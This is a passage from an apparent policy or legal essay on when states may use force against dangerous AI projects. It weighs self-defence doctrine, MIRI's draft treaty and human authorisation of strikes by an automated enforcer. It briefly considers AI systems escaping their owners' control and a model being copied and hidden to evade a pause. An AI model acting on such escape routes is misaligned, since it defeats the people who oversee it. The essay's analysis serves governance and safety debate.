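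Using force against the secret project is much harder to justify. Self-defence does not cover the danger that it might escape its owner's control. A state that relied on Bethlehem's factors might argue that the scale of the harm and the lack of later opportunities to act make up for the absence of a plan to attack. That argument would fail Schmitt's stricter test. If a veto kept the Security Council from acting, other states would have to rely on chip controls, bargaining and perhaps sabotage that falls short of a use of force.

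Force against a lawful rival project should be easy to rule out, because the project has broken no rule and losing influence to it is not an armed attack. Bostrom's argument supports policing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it does not justify force here either. Only the view that allows force against a growing capability leaves the project at risk, since a government can easily come to see a powerful system with foreign values as hostile. Supporters of that view propose limits, such as requiring a record of aggression or a treaty breach, which would protect the project as long as someone other than the enforcer applied them.

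### Conditions for acting early

Some conditions recur in these cases, whichever view one starts from.

An enforcer should act only against a specific breach of a rule that existed before the project began. This protects the third project and makes it harder to attack rivals merely for being rivals. Supporters of the Bush doctrine would object that a dangerous state may not have broken any rule. Outsiders also cannot break a treaty they never signed, so the rule would have to come from the Security Council or from general international law. On the strict view of Article 51, a breach alone never justifies force.

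The enforcer should also wait until its last effective chance to act. How long it can wait depends on its strength. Suppose a project would become impossible to stop in 60 days, shutting it down takes 5 days, and the enforcer wants a safety margin of 10. It then has 45 days for inspections and bargaining. If the project might become unstoppable in as little as 20 days, it has only 5. An enforcer that could shut down any data centre within an hour could wait much longer than a state that had to prepare an air raid, so a more powerful enforcer has less excuse for acting early. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody knows when a project will become unstoppable, which is why their draft sets its limits so far in advance. That uncertainty is a good reason for early inspections, but it does less to justify early bombing.

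The enforcer should try reversible measures first. If its suspicion was wrong, a paused training run can restart and sealed chips can go back to their owner, but the damage from an explosion can't be undone. MIRI likewise describes an escalation from sanctions through cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. Anyone who expects AI to improve itself within days might object that a pause warns the owner to copy the model and hide it. Cutting the site's outside connections at the same time would reduce that risk, though it might not help if the owner already had a copy elsewhere.

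A person should have to authorise any measure that could kill someone or destroy a facility. Roscini would accept slightly less human control, letting a machine decide if a person can interrupt it, for example when a peaceful alternative appears or the Security Council takes effective measures. Grimal and Pollard would let the machine authorise at least some early action, since it may detect what its commanders cannot. Speed is the best argument for their position, but it mostly supports automatic pauses. Anyone approving a strike also needs to see the reasons for it, because a person shown only "90 per cent likely" can do little more than agree. Roscini warns that people tend to defer to such systems until their approval becomes a "rubber stamp".

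Outside review matters most when the enforcer's own sponsors are involved. The reviewers would need the system's records and the evidence it relied on, and no sponsor should be able to block their findings. Washington and Beijing would probably refuse these terms, as would intelligence services that want to protect their sources. MIRI's draft instead leaves review to the two governments. That may be the only arrangement they would sign, but it gives smaller countries little reason to believe that the enforcer is not protecting a monopoly.

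Finally, when the enforcer is wrong, the states that operate it should compensate the injured, the families of the dead and the owners of harmless projects, since an AI system has no money of its own. Article XII contains no such duty. Powerful governments would resist one, and MIRI could object that the fear of paying might make them hesitate to act against the one project that was dangerous. But, like the penalties that Buchanan and Keohane propose, the cost would mainly deter governments that were unsure of the danger.
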